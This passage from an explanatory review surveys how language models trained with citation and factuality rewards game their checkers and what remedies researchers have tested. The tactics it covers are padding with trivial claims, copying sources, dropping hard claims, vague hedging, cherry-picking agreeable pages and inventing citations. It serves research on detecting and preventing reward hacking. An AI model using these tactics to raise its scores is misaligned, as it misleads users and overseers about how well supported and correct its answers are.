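Vaguer wording is harder to measure. "The ferry may run in winter" is easier to support than "the ferry runs daily in winter", and a strict checker should accept it if the source supports only the weaker claim. Pham and colleagues measured an extreme form of vagueness, sentences that add nothing to the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. When they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) with the copying penalty, such sentences rose from 24% to 30% across five test sets, while refusals rose only from 5% to 7%. Subtler hedging has not been measured, so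 the only reason to expect it is the argument that the reward favors it.

The evidence is weakest for the danger that worried the WebGPT and GopherCite teams, that a model will choose pages because they agree with its answer. WebGPT did accept the assumptions in questions and quote unreliable sites, but nobody showed that the reward made it do so more often. The checker can't detect this problem because it reads only the pages the model chose.

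| Way to raise the score | Why recall and precision miss it | What would reveal it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding trivial claims | Every claim counts equally | A score for relevance or importance | Observed in training |
| Copying the source | Copied text has real support | The share of copied words | Observed in training |
| Dropping hard claims | Missing claims don't count | A score for correct and complete content | Observed in training |
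| Vaguer wording | Weak claims need less evidence | A test for claims that add nothing | Observed for empty sentences, argued for hedging |
| Choosing an agreeable page | The checker reads only that page | A search for contrary sources | Argued, with early signs |

A cruder way to pass a citation check is to invent a source, which works only if nobody looks it up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* gave 900 questions to open models without search. Some were base models, which had only been pretrained, and others had been trained further to follow instructions and please users. Asking for citations sharply increased the share that were invented in the further-trained models, but not in the three original base models tested. A simple preference model that saw only surface features of citations favored the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited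 more. This fits reward hacking, but the models may just have been following the instruction to cite. The study concludes "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

### Remedies

Weighting claims by importance removes the gain from padding. In the ferry example, if the claim about winter counts five times as much as each of the other nine, the supported share is 7 out of 14, or 50%. Adding the ten trivial claims with a weight of zero leaves it at 50%. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that biographies with false key facts scored badly on their first few claims, but their scores rose as more claims followed. *Core* (2024) found that uninformative or repeated content could lift the scores of corrupted biographies above those of clean ones. Scoring only selected claims that were informative and distinct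 prevented this. Both papers tested ways of measuring, so they don't show what a model would learn if trained on the weighted score.

Training results support a simpler version, a separate reward for relevance. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adding one raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, and factual precision was still 23 points higher than in the original model. But the relevance reward needs enough weight. Giving much more weight to detail lowered the win rate to 45.7%. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the method whose reward rose with irrelevant claims also had a relevance term, but the factuality term outweighed it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, and reports better results than other training methods based on rubrics.

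Another option is to decide which claims matter before the model answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) does this for questions that take several steps to solve. The reward depends on whether the model has identified the people or things in each step, whether its cited pages support those steps, and whether the supported steps connect to the final answer. Adding irrelevant claims would earn no extra reward.

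Pham and colleagues instead changed which sentences earn credit. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, credits a sentence only if the model wrote most of it itself, it adds information beyond the question, and the sources support it. The method also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no credit for the good ones around it. Across four models and five test sets, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

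The new method's average support score was 90.6%, compared with 92.7% for the support reward with a KL penalty. But two LLM judges rated the new method's answers about as good as the original model's, while they preferred the original's answers to those of the higher-scoring version. On the one test set with known short answers, the new method's model found about as many of them as the original did, within one percentage point. The method therefore prevented the loss of answer quality but didn't make the answers noticeably more correct. It also made models less likely to refuse when the sources didn't contain the answer, and it still counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing.

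Scoring correctness separately works only if false claims lower the score. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The judge scored the original report higher than the altered one in 93.9% of pairs when it used DeepRubric's criteria, and in 86.8% when it used criteria that a model had written from the question and some search results. The judge would probably miss a single false claim more often, because several errors are easier to notice than one.

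DR Tulu's training also penalizes bad habits as they appear. A language model compares the agent's reports and writes new criteria, some of them negative. Shao and colleagues say such criteria can suppress, for example, copying done to raise citation precision, but they demonstrate the effect on a different habit, the agent's tendency to put Python code into a survey article.

The WebGPT and GopherCite teams both proposed debate as a way to counter cherry-picked sources. One model would argue for a claim, and another would look for evidence against it, such as failed replications that the first model left out. Neither team tested this. Jain and colleagues found that two-sided arguments made no difference to their raters, but that wasn't a real test of debate either, because one assistant wrote both sides and hadn't been trained to win.

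The last remedy is to evaluate a model with a different checker from the one used in training, because a model can learn a particular checker's mistakes. Shao and colleagues found that the versions of DR Tulu with the highest training reward weren't always the best on outside tests, and they give the change of judge as one possible reason. Pham and colleagues used three other automatic checkers as well as people. On questions that call for an explanation, people found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training with the new method, down from 33.2%, so the improvement didn't come only from exploiting the training checker's mistakes.

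A second checker wouldn't have exposed the model that copied its sources. Two checkers not used in training also scored copied sentences as better supported than ones the model wrote itself, and so did people. The length of the answers, the share of copied words and the missing answers revealed the problem.
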